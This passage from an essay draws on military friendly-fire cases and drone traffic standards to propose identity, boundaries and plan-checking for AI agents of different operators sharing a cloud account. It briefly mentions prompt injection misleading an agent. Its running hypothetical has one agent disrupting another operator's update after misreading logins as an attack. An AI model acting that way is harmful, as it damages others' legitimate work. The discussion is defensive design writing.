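Neither remedy would have been enough on the American cruiser *Gettysburg*, where the faults were on the ship. On the night of 21 December 2024, it was protecting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea from drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. It fired one missile at each of two F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

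The Navy published its investigation a year later. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF had failed repeatedly and in several ways. The display sometimes showed old information. The system also sometimes did not match replies with the ships' shared radar picture, which is a failure of the fifth step. The sailors on watch that night did not know IFF was not working.

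Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, could have served as a second check, but it had been unreliable for weeks. That evening it was down for about three hours, Air Force Times reports. The sailors believed all friendly aircraft had landed, so they labelled the two jets "unknown", and the ship's crew then mistook the first for a Houthi cruise missile. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

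Other sources of information were also weak. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead had problems too. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

The *Gettysburg* had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), the Navy's summary of its findings, lists the lack of integrated training first among the causes. The investigators also held the ship's captain responsible because the information available to him did not justify the decision to shoot.

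A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. People on the *Gettysburg* had also noticed the failures but had not properly reported them up the chain of command. A person about to act on an identification can therefore be unaware that others in the organisation know the system is unreliable.

### Two cases from 2026

Much less public information is available about the two latest cases. On 2 March 2026, early in the war between the United States and Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, and said the cause was under investigation. No official findings appear to have been published since.

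Neither government's first statement named the unit that fired, as Jennings (2026) noted in *Iran conflict 2026*. The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing three unnamed people familiar with initial reports, that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles shortly after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. TWZ could not independently confirm this account in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026).

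It is also unknown why the pilot, if it was a pilot, did not recognise the F-15Es. Both types of aircraft carry IFF. The Aviationist suggests wrong codes or a malfunction as possible causes, but adds that a missing reply is not enough reason to fire. Western procedures normally require a pilot to identify the aircraft by sight if other methods fail.

If each transponder independently had a 2% chance of failing to reply, all three would fail together about once in 125,000 encounters. So if all three aircraft did appear silent, a shared cause, such as outdated codes or a fault in the interrogator, is much more likely than three separate failures. But the pilot may never have queried them, or may have received valid replies and fired anyway.

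On 4 December 2026, the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later, CENTCOM announced a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that the Pentagon said that same day that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". An unnamed official confirmed to him that American forces had fired on the jet.

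Slayton (2026) noted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* that it was unclear whether a weapon hit the F-16 directly. The full investigation was still under way, and the early statements did not mention IFF. The case confirms that such accidents still happen within one country's forces, but it is not evidence that IFF failed.

### Identifiers, signatures and registries

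Software agents need something similar to identification friend or foe (IFF), the system in which an aircraft's transponder only has to show which side the aircraft is on. An agent's identity also has to lead to an operator, because dozens of legitimate companies may be operating in the same account.

A scheme for identifying agents and their operators has three parts. An identifier is a name belonging to one agent and tied to the operator responsible for it. A signature lets others check that a request came from the agent with that name. A registry is a shared list that gives the operator's name and contact details for each identifier, along with the data needed to check the agent's signatures.

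A signed request works as follows:

1. The operator creates two matching keys, which are long numbers. The agent's system keeps the private key secret, and the registry publishes the public key.
2. For each request, the agent's software adds its identifier, the time and a number that it never uses twice. It then uses the private key to calculate a signature over the whole message.
3. The receiver looks up the identifier in the registry and gets the public key.
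4. The receiver uses that key to check the signature. If anyone has altered the message, the check fails.
5. The receiver rejects any message that is too old or repeats an earlier number, so an eavesdropper cannot simply send a copy.

This design avoids one weakness of military IFF. A Patriot battery needs the current secret codes before it can question an aircraft, and delivering them safely to a unit in the field is difficult. Public keys are not secret, so any operator can download them. However, an operator with an outdated copy of the registry will reject valid signatures made with new keys.

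The matching step is harder. In the cloud account, A's agent sends its requests to the cloud provider, not to B's agent, which sees the logins only in the account's log. If the log records only "administrator", B's agent cannot connect the logins to A, even if the provider has verified a signature from A's agent. The identifier has to appear in the log next to each action.

Shared credentials cause the same problem. If A's agent, two of A's engineers and the customer's staff all use one administrator account, a valid login doesn't show which of them is using it, or whether someone has stolen the credentials.

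### Standards in progress

Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that still limit what operators can do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on part of the problem. Its February 2026 draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a demonstration project built from existing standards. The table shows what some of those standards could do for A and B.

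| Standard | What it does | Possible use in the cloud account |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Give a running program a cryptographic identity | Tell A's update agent apart from A's other software |
| OpenID Connect | Passes on verified information about identity | Show on whose behalf A's agent is acting |
| OAuth | Issues tokens that grant access to a service | Let A's agent update servers but not read customer data |
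| SCIM | Creates, changes and removes identities across systems | Remove A's agent everywhere when its contract ends |

The first two concern who an agent is or whom it acts for, while OAuth concerns what it may do. An agent can prove its identity and still lack permission for the action it is attempting.

Many basic questions were still open. Booth and colleagues asked what information an agent's identity should contain, and whether the identity should last or change with each task. A lasting identity lets other operators build a record of the agent's behaviour. An identity that expires with the task is less useful to a thief, but other operators can connect it to earlier tasks only if it also names the agent's operator.

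The draft focuses on agents inside an enterprise, where an organisation has more control over them. It explicitly leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The planned guidance may therefore help A and B if both are under contract to the customer, but it will not solve the problem of identifying a stranger's agent in an open environment.

The draft drew more than 600 formal responses. The project was still at the planning stage in November, according to the notice for a conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has meanwhile started a series of posts on the subject, including *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

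In September NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines for protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Many of these tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief with one looks exactly like the legitimate agent.

*Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals for authorising agents, both called AAuth. One has gone to the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards group, and the other would extend OAuth. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is developing a third scheme called AIMS. Having several groups at work need not mean wasted effort, since *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) found less direct duplication than one might expect between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium.

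Agents from different operators may identify themselves in different formats. A system that reads only one format will treat an agent with a valid identity in another as unidentified. Operators should therefore ask each other which formats their agents use before the agents meet, and should not treat an unreadable identity as a false one.

### One party posing as many

Identifiers are of little use if anyone can create thousands of them. One party can then pretend to be many to gain influence or escape a limit, which security engineers call a Sybil attack.

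AI agents can far outnumber the people who run them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, listed about 1.5 million agents, but the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind them, an average of 88 agents per person. The owners may not have meant to deceive anyone, since one person can have good reasons to run many agents. But a reader who took each account for a separate participant would have greatly overestimated the number of independent voices.

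Counting agents instead of operators could do practical damage. Suppose a shared list of attackers adds an address as soon as 20 agents report it. One operator with 88 agents could add a competitor's address by itself, and an honest operator could add the wrong address if its agents all made the same error. Quotas for each agent have a similar weakness. If ten agents receive equal shares of a limited service and nine belong to one company, that company gets 90% of it.

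The remedy is to count operators. The list could require reports from several unrelated operators, and the quota could give each operator one share to divide among its agents. Both rules need a registry that checks who the operators are.

That check can be lax or strict. A registry that accepts any email address will stop few cheats. One that demands company documents or a deposit makes false identities more expensive, but it also keeps out individuals and small firms, and a determined cheat can still set up several companies. The problem is smaller in a federated arrangement, where someone has usually admitted each operator, than in an open environment, where no one has. In the cloud example, the customer has signed contracts with both A and B.

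### What an identity is worth

An operator can use a verified identity to learn whom to call and whom to hold responsible, but not whether the agent is safe. The Patriot battery that targeted the F-16 in 2003 was on the pilot's own side and was still dangerous to him. Similarly, the signature of A's agent remains valid even if the agent has a bad instruction or a software error, or if an attacker has planted instructions in a document it reads (prompt injection).

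Identification is one of the easier measures to introduce, because A can start signing its requests without anyone's permission. B benefits as soon as it can check the signatures, even if other companies don't sign theirs. Checking a signature takes a tiny fraction of a second, so it does not delay the response to a real attack.

When few legitimate agents sign their requests, a missing signature is only weak evidence that a contact is hostile. Suppose again that 5% of contacts are hostile and never sign, but that only 10% of legitimate agents sign. Of every 1,000 contacts, 905 would then be unsigned and 50 of those would be hostile, so an unsigned contact would be hostile with probability 5.5%, hardly more than the 5% for contacts overall. A signature can still clear a known agent during the first years of such a scheme, but a missing signature would become informative only if nearly all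 legitimate agents signed, for instance because the cloud provider required it.

If a registry goes offline or a key expires, many legitimate agents will look unknown at once. When B can no longer identify several familiar agents within the same minute, it should suspect a fault in the registry or its own software before it suspects an attack.

### Names in the cloud account

The customer could set up a small registry for the account before A and B start work. Each entry would need only a few items:

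- the agent's identifier and public key
- the operator's legal name
- a contact who can answer at any hour
- all credentials that the agent may use, including backups
- the date on which the entry expires

The customer would also have to make sure the provider's log includes the identifier with every login. A's agent would get its own credentials, so nobody else's actions appear under its name.

On the night of the update, B's agent again sees administrator logins on forty servers within a few minutes. This time the logins appear in the log under the name of A's update agent. That rules out an unknown intruder, but someone may have stolen A's key or misled its agent. B can call the contact in the registry and ask whether A has started an update. If A says no, B has a much better reason to disable the credential, and A can start to investigate.

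The backup credential no longer makes matters worse. If B's agent disables the first credential and A's agent switches to the second, the same name appears in the log again. B's agent can then recognise that the same operator is retrying its work, whereas before it took the switch for an intruder finding another way in.

If the log shows no name, B's agent should first test the identification system by making a harmless login under its own identifier and checking whether its name appears. If it doesn't, the agent can infer very little from the missing names on the other forty logins. Even if the test succeeds, A's signing software may have failed, so the agent still needs a rule for unidentified contacts. B has to set that rule when it limits its own agent.

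Like the Tornado's crew, A cannot detect this problem from its own side. As a simple equivalent of the check after take-off, A's agent can perform one harmless action before each update, and B's agent or the customer's system can report the name under which A's agent appeared. If that name is "unknown", A can postpone the update and repair the fault while all forty servers are still running.

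## Dividing the space: lines, areas and boxes

Two agents that can identify each other may still damage each other's work if both are free to change the same server. Armed forces make such encounters rarer by dividing up the ground and airspace and deciding in advance who may fire where. The method has a mixed record. In the 1991 Gulf War, the position of one line helped retreating Iraqi divisions escape, and American soldiers who had unknowingly crossed another line killed a fellow American soldier.

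### Eight measures

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual *Joint Fire Support* (2019) sorts these measures into two groups. A permissive measure lets a force attack in an area with less coordination or none. A restrictive measure forbids or limits attacks unless the force coordinates them first.

Both build on the boundary, a line that separates the areas of neighbouring units. A unit may move and fire inside its own boundaries without close coordination. It normally fires across them only if the neighbour has agreed.

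| Measure | What it permits or forbids | Who may set it | How it appears and carries its date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated fire line | Ground and naval weapons may fire beyond it at any time, within the boundaries of the headquarters that set it | Usually a brigade or division commander | Dashed black line, with the headquarters above and the date and time below |
| Fire support coordination line | Speeds up attacks beyond it; aircraft need the land commander's approval to strike short of it | Land or amphibious force commander, after consulting the others | Solid black line, labelled in the same way |
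| Free-fire area | Any weapon may fire into it without further coordination | The commander with authority over the area, usually at division level or higher | Solid outline, with headquarters and date inside |
| Kill box | Aircraft may attack ground targets inside it without further coordination; forces not taking part must stay out | The land, air or maritime commander whom the attacks support | Type, start time and duration, announced by voice and data link |
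| Airspace coordination area | Keeps aircraft in a block of air reasonably safe from friendly ground fire | The airspace control authority; a battalion or higher for an informal one | Outline with altitudes and times; informal ones seldom appear on maps |
| Restrictive fire line | Forbids fire across it without coordination with the force on the other side | The commander common to two converging forces | Solid black line, with headquarters and date |
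| No-fire area | Forbids all fire into it, with two exceptions | A unit of any size | Outline filled with diagonal lines, with headquarters and date |
| Restrictive fire area | Forbids fire that exceeds stated limits | Usually a battalion or higher | Outline, with the limits written inside or in a named order |

The date is a compact code, such as 080800ZAUG for 08:00 universal time on 8 August. A measure may also have an end date, and the manual's sample restrictive fire area lasts 48 hours. Headquarters send each new measure to the units above, below and beside them by message, database update or map overlay. Their staff should then confirm with liaison officers that the change has reached everyone.

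Permissive measures remove only the need to coordinate, so a crew firing into a free-fire area must still identify its target and obey the law of war. The restrictive fire line, the no-fire area and the restrictive fire area apply to the effects of fire as well as the fire itself, so a unit may not shell a point just outside a no-fire area if fragments would land inside.

The no-fire area has two exceptions that also matter for software. The headquarters that set the area can approve a particular attack inside it. And if an enemy inside the area attacks a friendly unit that needs immediate protection, the unit may respond with the minimum force needed to defend itself.

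### Why one line can be both permissive and restrictive

The fire support coordination line has caused the most argument. The Joint Chiefs of Staff class it as permissive because it speeds up attacks on the far side. Air commanders also see it as a restriction on the near side, where friendly troops may be close to any target and the land commander has to approve each strike. Beyond the line, aircraft have more freedom, but ground forces must coordinate with other commanders before they fire.

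The line's distance from the front therefore determines who needs whose permission. Suppose an army's guns reach 30 km. If the line is also at 30 km, the guns cover the near side and aircraft cover the far side. If the army moves the line out to 100 km, it creates a strip 70 km deep that its guns cannot reach and aircraft cannot attack without permission.

If the army also has missiles that reach 100 km and the line stays at 30 km, its missile crews must coordinate every shot at a target beyond the line. Once the two forces can reach the same ground, no position of the line suits both.

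### The dispute in 1991

*Synchronizing Airpower and Firepower in the Deep Battle* (Laughbaum, 1999) traces the American dispute to this change in range. Until the mid-1980s, the coordination line usually lay at the limit of artillery range, 10 to 20 km ahead of the troops, and served as an unofficial border between the Army and the Air Force. Then the Army began to buy Apache attack helicopters and long-range missiles.

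During the air campaign that opened the Gulf War, the line ran along Saudi Arabia's northern border. The air commander, General Charles Horner, required Army units to get clearance before firing beyond it, partly to protect aircraft from American shells and missiles. Clearance typically took 30 minutes to two hours. The 1st Cavalry Division complained that the line hindered attacks on Iraqi artillery and on targets that appeared unexpectedly. In its after-action report, the Army objected that joint doctrine clearly described the line as permissive.

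On 27 February, as the Iraqi army fled Kuwait, the US Army's two corps each moved the line outwards. VII Corps moved its section beyond the coastal highway, about 80 km ahead of its forward troops, because it expected to advance quickly and feared that aircraft would hit its troops. Horner asked the theatre commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, to move it back, but Schwarzkopf left it there. The corps' attack then stalled. Aircraft could strike short of the line only as close air support, with a controller directing each attack, which was too slow to stop a whole army. Two divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, escaped.

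XVIII Airborne Corps moved its section of the line north of the Euphrates, where the coalition had no ground troops and planned to send none. According to Laughbaum, the corps wanted to use its Apaches there without asking the air commander. Iraqi columns were crossing a causeway inside the new line, and no controllers were near enough to direct strikes on them. Schwarzkopf took 15 hours to move the line back.

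Laughbaum was an Air Force pilot, and his account favours the air side, although he also reports the Army's complaints. *Joint Fire Drill* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1998) briefly gives the same explanation, that Army artillery could not reach the fleeing forces and the Air Force was not allowed to attack them. The line cannot have been the only cause, because a faster ground advance would also have closed the gap.

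### The same gap in 2003

The Army itself provides better evidence that the gap was real. In its report on the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Third Infantry Division complained that the coordination line was about 140 km ahead of it, when the usual distance was 30 to 40 km. That left roughly 100 km of "dead space" between the area the division could influence and the area where the air headquarters planned its attacks. The division had asked for a closer line, but its superiors usually refused because other units in the corps had helicopters and missiles with a longer reach.

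V Corps, the division's superior headquarters, filled the gap by choosing targets there and sending close air support aircraft to attack them. *Joint Fires as They Were Meant to Be* describes this practice as innovative and flexible. The division credited the corps with finding and hitting moving targets faster than the air headquarters, which had once bombed 200 empty revetments. But it complained that the corps kept striking inside the division's zone without asking for a kill box, often without checking for conflicts, and never reported the results.

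The division and its partners also disagreed about what "coordination" meant. Under the doctrine then in force, anyone attacking beyond the line had to inform the affected commanders, but could go ahead in exceptional circumstances if that proved impossible. Such attacks also had to fit the priorities of the commander who had set the line, which the division read as a right to refuse them. Informing a neighbour, consulting it and obtaining its consent are different duties, and an agreement between operators should name the one that applies to each action.

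Moving the line caused another problem. Air planners worked in 24-hour cycles, while ground troops wanted the line to move whenever they advanced. A target could be beyond the line when a planner assigned it and short of the line when the aircraft arrived. The division proposed that crews check in with a control aircraft before attacking and take new instructions if the line had moved. Agents likewise need to check the limits again just before they act, because a plan that was within the limits when they made it may no longer be.

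Officers have proposed several reforms. Laughbaum wanted the joint commander to set the line no further out than ordinary artillery can reach, and doctrine to class it as restrictive. The Air Force general Merrill McPeak suggested that each commander own all the forces used in their part of the battlefield. This would remove much of the need to coordinate, but as the Air Force officer Terry L. New points out, it would also end close air support as a main Air Force function.

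As a compromise, the 2019 doctrine still classes the line as permissive and lets the land commander set it, but requires that commander to coordinate before firing beyond it. More recently, the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin described the traditional combination of altitudes and a coordination line as "cumbersome at scale". NATO's air command is testing an alternative in which a corps receives the airspace out to the line and divides it into three or four sectors.

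### A boundary crossed by mistake

Early on the same day, 27 February, the boundary between these two corps failed on the ground. *Operation Desert Storm* (1995), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for the US Congress, reconstructs what happened.

The 3rd Armored Cavalry Regiment, part of XVIII Airborne Corps, was moving east along the boundary, with the 1st Armored Division of VII Corps to the south. Before the offensive, the two units had agreed on meeting points, exchanged liaison officers and assigned people to keep in contact by sight and radio. By the middle of the second morning, one of the division's brigades had moved 18 km ahead of the regiment's nearest squadron, and this contact had lapsed.

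The regiment had orders to capture an airfield just north of the boundary, an east–west grid line on the map. The orders gave three different sets of coordinates for the airfield, one of them south of the boundary. The regiment asked the neighbouring division for a 5 km buffer zone so that it could shell the area safely. The division refused because it had supply vehicles there.

The regiment's commander at first reacted sensibly, cancelling artillery fire close to the boundary and turning the attack to run alongside the boundary instead of towards it. His headquarters ordered the attacking squadron not to fire across it. But the captain leading the southernmost troop, a company-sized unit, did not know about the change of direction or where the boundary was. Nobody told the troop commanders that friendly forces might be to the south.

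In the dark, the captain's troop mistook a fence that was not on its maps for the edge of the airfield. The airstrip was about 2 km to the north-east, and the fence ran across the boundary. The troop drove in and turned south. The captain had a satellite navigation receiver that would have shown the error, but he did not check the troop's position against the map.

About a kilometre beyond the boundary, five American engineers were waiting with a broken-down ammunition carrier. Two of them recognised the approaching tanks as American and tried to signal with an infrared light. The troop saw human figures among what looked like buildings, and fired. The captain said his first shots were warning shots aimed away from the figures, but the engineers said the shots came straight at them. Moments later the captain's crew reported return fire and the troop attacked in earnest, wounding a sergeant.

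The squadron commander then drove forward despite a radio warning that the boundary was 800 metres away. His gunner shot and killed Corporal Douglas Lance Fielder 7 minutes and 15 seconds after the first shots.

Army investigators twice concluded that everyone had acted reasonably. GAO concluded instead that the commanders had lost control of their units and broken their own orders to fire only if fired upon and not to fire south of the boundary. GAO's reading fits the evidence better, because several people in the regiment had seen American-type vehicles before the fatal shots and the engineers had not fired at all. GAO suggests that the "return fire" may have been sparks from the troop's own bullets striking the vehicles, or the warning shots themselves.

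Every shot came from the engineers' side of the boundary. A gunner who believes he is still north of a line will not realise that an order against firing across it applies to him. He has to check his own position as well as the target's.

A line also has to be in the system that people use to aim. Hillman (1993), in *Task Force 1-41 Infantry*, describes giving an Apache battalion a copy of his unit's map lines before an operation earlier that month. The battalion's commander explained that on a mission his pilots relied on their onboard navigation instead. A week later, Apaches that had been called in to help Hillman's unit at night struck two of the unit's vehicles, killing two soldiers and injuring six. The unit's review concentrated on target identification and keeping track of direction, so the missing lines may not have been the cause. But an operator repeats this arrangement if it puts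 its limits in a contract and leaves them out of its agent's permissions.

### Drawing lines without a common commander

The main objection to borrowing these measures is that they depend on a commander whom both sides obey, and A and B have none. The restrictive fire line requires one by definition.

The no-fire area has the same problem, even though any unit may declare one. Other units respect a battalion's no-fire area because their own superiors expect them to follow the same doctrine. Operator B can publish a list of things that operator A's agent must not touch, but A has no duty to obey it.

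The Gulf War suggests that a common commander is less useful than the objection assumes. Both corps and the air commander answered to Schwarzkopf, who still took 15 hours to correct one line and did not move the other. The regiment and the division settled the buffer zone themselves within a few hours. One made a request, the other refused and explained why, and the first changed its plan. The failure came later, within the regiment. However, both units belonged to one army and could have appealed to the same superior, which made a refusal easier to accept.

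For agents, the best substitute for command is usually the resource owner. The customer cannot give A's agent orders, but it can have the cloud provider refuse any request that crosses a line. In one respect this is stronger than command, because a request to delete a protected disk fails even if the agent was never given the rule, whereas a shell does not stop at a line on a map. The provider applies the rule in a fraction of a second, even to an agent whose operator has agreed to nothing.

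However, the customer has authority only over its own account, so it cannot decide whether B may put A's address on a list shared with other companies. It may also know too little to draw good lines, since it hired A and B for their expertise. It could ask the two companies to propose the lines together, then decide only the points they disagree on.

An agreement between two operators can cover what no single owner controls. The military has a partial precedent in the checks staff officers make before a multinational operation to see which international agreements on these measures apply to the forces taking part. An agreement between two operators does not bind a third, and if one breaks it, the other can usually only claim damages later. It is most likely to hold when both sides would lose something soon after a breach, such as the customer's business. In an open environment with no common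 owner and no agreement, an operator can enforce lines only around what it owns.

Someone also has to decide who may move a line. In 1991 each corps moved its own, and the air commander could only protest. American doctrine mostly makes prohibitions easier to set than permissions. Any unit may declare a no-fire area, but declaring a free-fire area usually requires a division commander. A and B could adopt a similar rule, under which either may immediately protect one of its own resources for a few hours, but only the customer may extend the protection or give an agent more freedom to act.

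### Marking up the cloud account

Most of the military measures have a software counterpart. The table applies them to the customer's account; the numbers are only examples.

| Military measure | Software counterpart | Use in the cloud account |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Separate accounts | A's update tools, B's evidence and the customer's forty servers each get their own account |
| No-fire area | Protected resource | A cannot alter the security log or B's saved disk copies; B cannot disable A's update credential |
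| Restrictive fire area | Limits on actions, by area | On the forty servers, A may restart five at a time and B may isolate two; anything more needs the customer's consent |
| Restrictive fire line | A line between two tasks that approach each other | A updates from server 1 upwards while B repairs from server 40 downwards; neither passes server 20 without asking |
| Free-fire area | Disposable test copy | Either agent may change or delete anything |
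| Kill box | Exclusive area with a time limit | A may change ten named servers from 01:00 to 02:00; B's agent only watches them |
| Coordination line | A point at which the duty to ask changes | B may block outside addresses at once and report it afterwards; inside the account it must ask before exceeding its limits |
| Airspace coordination area | Separate layers of one machine | A changes programs, and B changes network rules |

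Ordinary access controls can enforce some of these limits, such as preventing A from deleting a disk copy. They usually do not keep counts, so a limit of two isolated servers at a time needs an extra program that receives B's requests and counts the isolated servers.

The 1991 accident suggests how to write the limits down. Each entry should have a start time, an end time and a version number, and should use the provider's permanent identifier for a resource. A display name can change or refer to two things, just as the regiment's orders gave three locations for one airfield. The agent should ask the provider which account it is in before it acts. A label such as "production" may cover servers on both sides of a line, which makes it as unreliable as the fence. The agent should also pass the limits on to any helper it starts, so that none of them is in the captain's position.

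On the night of the update, A's agent logs in to the first ten servers during its hour. B's agent sees the logins and leaves those servers alone. If A's agent logs in to an eleventh server, B's agent is allowed to isolate that server and one other. A mistake can therefore immediately take at most two servers out of service, whereas in the original accident B's agent stopped the update on all forty.

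The protection also gives an intruder who has stolen A's credential the same hour of freedom, just as Iraqi troops benefited from a line meant to help the Americans. Keeping areas small and brief limits the damage. If A had exclusive use of all forty servers for an eight-hour night, an intruder could exploit 320 server-hours. If A instead had ten servers for each of four separate hours, the total would be 40 server-hours, one-eighth as much.

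B also needs an exception for real attacks, like the one for a force under fire from a no-fire area. If someone uses A's credential to copy customer data out of the account, B's agent could end that session but leave the credential alone.

The exception should depend on evidence that B's own agent cannot create. In the desert, the troop may have mistaken the effects of its own shots for enemy fire, much as B's agent mistook A's switch to the backup credential for an attack. Data leaving for an unknown address is better evidence because B's agent does not cause it.

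### No distance between areas

Distance gives some protection from shellfire, which is why the regiment asked for a buffer zone. Software has no equivalent of distance. Two servers in separate accounts can fail together because both need the same login service, while two programs on one machine may have no effect on each other.

The two subnets in the Azure trial shared a dependency of this kind, and the layers in the table have the same weakness. For example, if B blocks a network port that A's installer uses, A's update fails even though B didn't change any programs.

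Lines between agents must therefore follow dependencies. Let an agent's area *S* be the set of resources it may change, and let *R*(*S*) be that set plus everything that depends on it, directly or through other resources. The areas of agents A and B are separate only if *R*(*S*<sub>A</sub>) contains nothing in *S*<sub>B</sub> and *R*(*S*<sub>B</sub>) contains nothing in *S*<sub>A</sub>.

Suppose one of A's forty servers translates machine names into network addresses, and B's alarm system uses it. The alarm then belongs to *R*(*S*<sub>A</sub>), although it is in a different account. If A's agent restarts that server, the alarm may go silent, and B's agent could take the silence for sabotage.

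The customer can either give B's alarm its own name service, which removes the dependency, or protect the shared server so that A must ask before restarting it. Both remedies require someone to know about the dependency, and dependency maps are seldom complete. The customer can find some of the missing dependencies by switching off each shared service in a test copy and seeing what stops working.

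Some shared resources cannot be divided by drawing a line. The provider's cap on processors applies to both agents wherever they work within the region, so the customer has to divide it by quantity, perhaps by reserving enough processors for A to replace five servers and letting B use the rest.

Software, unlike land, can be copied. Two agents that need to change the same program can each work on a branch, a separate copy of the code, without interfering with each other. But the branches have to be merged later, and changes that are correct alone may be wrong in combination. If A's agent renames a setting on its branch while B's agent writes a new security check that reads the old name, the merge may go through without an error and leave the check switched off. The customer should therefore let neither agent merge alone, and should run both companies' tests on the combined program before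 it goes to the forty servers.

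## Publishing plans and checking them for conflict

Fixed areas suit work that stays in one place and runs to a schedule. They are poorly suited to urgent updates, which nobody foresaw when the customer set the areas. They also waste capacity, because if ten servers belong to A from 01:00 to 02:00 and A finishes at 01:15, B still has to stay away until 02:00. Operators can instead publish each plan shortly before they act, so that others can work around it. Competing drone companies in Texas share airspace this way, with no air traffic controller to choose between them.

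### An exercise the pilots had not heard about

At about 02:00 on 18 April 2002, Canadian soldiers were practising with live ammunition at Tarnak Farm, a former al-Qaeda camp near Kandahar, Afghanistan. Two American F-16 pilots returning from a patrol saw the flashes and took them for fire aimed at aircraft. One pilot asked for permission to use his cannon. Controllers told him to hold fire while they found out more, but he declared self-defence and dropped a 500-pound bomb, which killed four soldiers and wounded eight. The controllers told the pilots that friendly forces were there only after the bomb hit.

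The Canadians had arranged the exercise with the airfield at Kandahar, but the pilots never heard about it. Investigators from both countries mainly blamed the pilots, who could have flown away from the supposed threat. Advance notice would not have improved the pilots' judgment, but it would have provided an innocent explanation for the flashes before anyone had to decide. B's agent had the same problem when it saw forty logins in a few minutes and knew of no update that would explain them.

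Publishing a notice is therefore only half of the job. The other half is making sure that nobody acts without having read it.

### Plans as blocks of space and time

ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), which engineers usually call F3548-21, contains the rules for publishing drones' plans and checking them for conflict. ASTM is a standards organisation, and UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system, a drone with its ground equipment. Each drone operator works through a supplier, a software service that exchanges plans with other suppliers. A large operator can be its own supplier.

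The published plan is called an operational intent. It consists of one or more blocks of airspace, each with limits in latitude, longitude and altitude and a start and end time. A delivery flight usually has a chain of overlapping blocks along its route. A drone inspecting a building may need only one block.

Two blocks conflict if they share at least one point in space and their times overlap. For blocks with spaces *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>2</sub>, start times *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>, and end times *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>, the test is:

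*V*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *V*<sub>2</sub> ≠ ∅, and *s*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *e*<sub>2</sub>, and *s*<sub>2</sub> ≤ *e*<sub>1</sub>

Two plans conflict if any block of one conflicts with any block of the other.

The supplier makes each block large enough to allow for wind, navigation errors and a late departure. The advantage of publishing blocks instead of a route is that only the supplier filing the plan needs to know how accurately each model of drone flies. The same advantage applies to agents, because A knows how long its updates take and B has no way to estimate it.

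### An index that refuses outdated plans

A discovery service keeps an index of each plan's rough location, its times and the supplier to contact, but no central computer stores the full plans. Because the index uses a coarse grid, a search sometimes returns a plan that is only nearby, but it does not miss a real overlap. The supplier that searched then fetches the details directly from the other supplier.

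Several organisations run synchronised copies of the index. *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes* (Rios, 2024) explains that this makes the index more robust, and that the industry did not have to choose one company to run it for everyone else.

Every plan has a version number, a unique value that changes whenever the plan does. To file a new plan, a supplier must cite the current version number of every plan that the index lists for that area and time. The supplier can get those numbers only by fetching the plans. If a number is missing or out of date, the index refuses the new plan and lists the ones the supplier missed. InterUSS, the open-source project behind the index software, includes this response in its automated tests.

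Database engineers and InterUSS both call this method optimistic concurrency control. Unlike a lock, it lets all parties prepare their changes at the same time. Just before accepting a party's change, the database checks whether anything that party relied on has changed. If so, that party starts again.

The method works well when plans rarely change. Suppose relevant plans change at random, on average *λ* times a minute, and a new plan takes *T* minutes to prepare. The chance that nothing changes during that time is *e*<sup>−*λT*</sup>, so the average number of attempts is *e*<sup>*λT*</sup>. If planning takes one minute, an agent needs 1.02 attempts on average when plans change once an hour, 2.7 when they change once a minute, and 20 when they change three times a minute. An agent may need a minute or more to work out a plan, so a heavily used resource still needs a lock or a queue.

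The index checks only that a supplier has obtained the other plans. It does not compare the blocks, so each supplier has to trust the others to compare them properly.

### Two deliveries over one crossroads

Suppose a grocer and a pharmacy deliver by drone in the same suburb through different suppliers. The times are invented.

1. At 14:00:00 the grocer's supplier asks the index for plans near a crossroads. There are none. A second later the pharmacy's supplier asks and gets the same answer.
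2. At 14:00:03 the grocer's supplier files a plan to cross between 14:10 and 14:12. The index accepts it, and the plan receives version number G1.
3. At 14:00:05 the pharmacy's supplier files a plan to cross at the same height between 14:11 and 14:13. It cites no version numbers because it knows of no other plans. The index refuses and lists the grocer's plan.
4. At 14:00:06 the pharmacy's supplier fetches that plan and finds an overlap from 14:11 to 14:12.
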